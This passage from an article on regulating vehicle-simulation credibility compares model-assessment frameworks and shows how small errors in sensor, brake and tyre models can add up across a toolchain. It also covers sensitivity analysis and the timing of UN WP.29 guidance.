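| NASA standard 7009B | Sets requirements for data, checks, reviews and management throughout a model's life | Demanding to maintain, so it suits high-risk uses |
| Predictive Capability Maturity Model | Rates six aspects of a model by maturity | Applies mainly to 3D models |
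| prostep ivip, from an industry association | Shows a model's strengths and weaknesses on a chart | Needs to include the model's design and specification |
| IRT SystemX, a French research institute | Uses a questionnaire with minimum scores in five areas | Relies on the answers given |
| EU regulation | Requires evidence for type approval | General and qualitative |

The paper concludes that these approaches are "largely declarative" because they depend on information that the model's developer reports and offer few ways to check it. This criticism comes partly from inside the industry. The paper's contributors include staff of Renault and Stellantis, and several work at IRT SystemX, which created one of the five frameworks.

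The problem is most serious when a manufacturer buys models from suppliers. A supplier can deliver a brake or radar model as a compiled program, which protects its know-how but stops the manufacturer from inspecting the equations. The manufacturer can only supply inputs, look at the outputs and trust the accompanying questionnaire.

Under the EU's March 2026 amendment, manufacturers must ensure, through contracts or similar arrangements, that their suppliers meet the relevant safety-management requirements. This gives manufacturers more leverage over suppliers, but a contract can't show whether a radar model is accurate.

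### Good parts, bad whole

Barbedienne and colleagues also object that all five frameworks assess individual models, while a toolchain connects many of them. Small errors that are acceptable separately can add up. In an earlier example, a car at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian 14 metres ahead and stops with 1.9 metres to spare. Suppose its toolchain contains three models, each slightly optimistic:

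| Model | Error | Extra distance the real car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detection 0.1 s too early | 1.4 m |
| Brake pressure | Build-up 0.1 s too short | 0.7 m |
| Tyres | Braking at 8 m/s² instead of 7.6 | 0.6 m |
| **All three** | | **2.7 m** |

None of these errors alone would change the verdict, but together they exceed the margin, and the real car hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h.

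The criticism applies less directly to the EU and UN rules, which refer to the credibility of a virtual toolchain as a whole, but an authority still needs a way to assess that credibility. Steimle and colleagues, approaching the problem from test planning, also found no generally accepted way to establish where a set of connected models is valid. Barbedienne and colleagues point out that manufacturers often lack physical data for the complete system, especially early in development, when there may be no car to test.

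They suggest measuring how much each model affects the result that matters. In the example, engineers would change one model at a time and see how far the stopping point moves. At 50 km/h, the sensor delay has the largest effect, so they should focus on validating the sensor model. The ranking depends on the scenario, though. Above about 110 km/h, the 5% error in braking adds more distance than the 0.1-second delay, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

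Established sensitivity analysis methods could do part of this work. The simplest method changes each parameter slightly from one starting point. A toolchain with 50 parameters then needs 51 runs, but the results may be wrong for other starting points. More thorough methods sample the whole range of parameter values and can need tens of thousands of runs. They also rank individual parameters rather than complete models, and work best when the output is a single number, such as stopping distance. The paper reviews these methods but does not offer a finished one for assembled toolchains.

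Euro NCAP's random checks avoid much of the problem. They compare the output of the complete simulation with a real car, so it doesn't matter which supplier built which model or what the supplier declared. The checks work only for scenarios that testers can stage safely. They would be of little use for a ten-car interaction on a motorway, where an authority would still have to rely on evidence about the simulation's parts.

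### Fixed thresholds or judgement?

A fixed accuracy threshold is easy to apply and treats every manufacturer alike, but it doesn't account for what the simulation is used for. An average error of half a metre may be harmless for a shuttle that keeps 5 metres from pedestrians, but unacceptable for a car that passes them with 60 centimetres to spare. Requiring the same accuracy for both would either waste effort on the shuttle's simulation or accept a simulation too inaccurate for the car.

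Improving a model's credibility also takes time, so Barbedienne and colleagues argue for balancing the effort against the benefit. The IRT SystemX questionnaire is one way to do this, because its minimum scores depend on the importance of the decision, the stage of development, and whether the model will become part of a larger toolchain.

New technology is another reason for regulators not to fix the details too soon. In October 2026, Japan presented a plan for deciding whether end-to-end driving systems need their own requirements, since their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. A credibility test built around object lists would be useless for these systems. An expert quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International said that simulation frameworks already had trouble covering all relevant aspects of driver assistance, and that automated driving was several times more complex.

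Judgement has a weakness, because the result depends on who is judging. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in others, so a lenient authority could affect road safety in those countries too. When Switzerland asked whether Regulation 185's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval, the UK replied that they apply only to those that grant it.

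WP.29's experts are writing guidance to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. They plan to submit it for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 could take effect about two months earlier, so the first authorities to assess a toolchain under it may have only a draft of the guidance.
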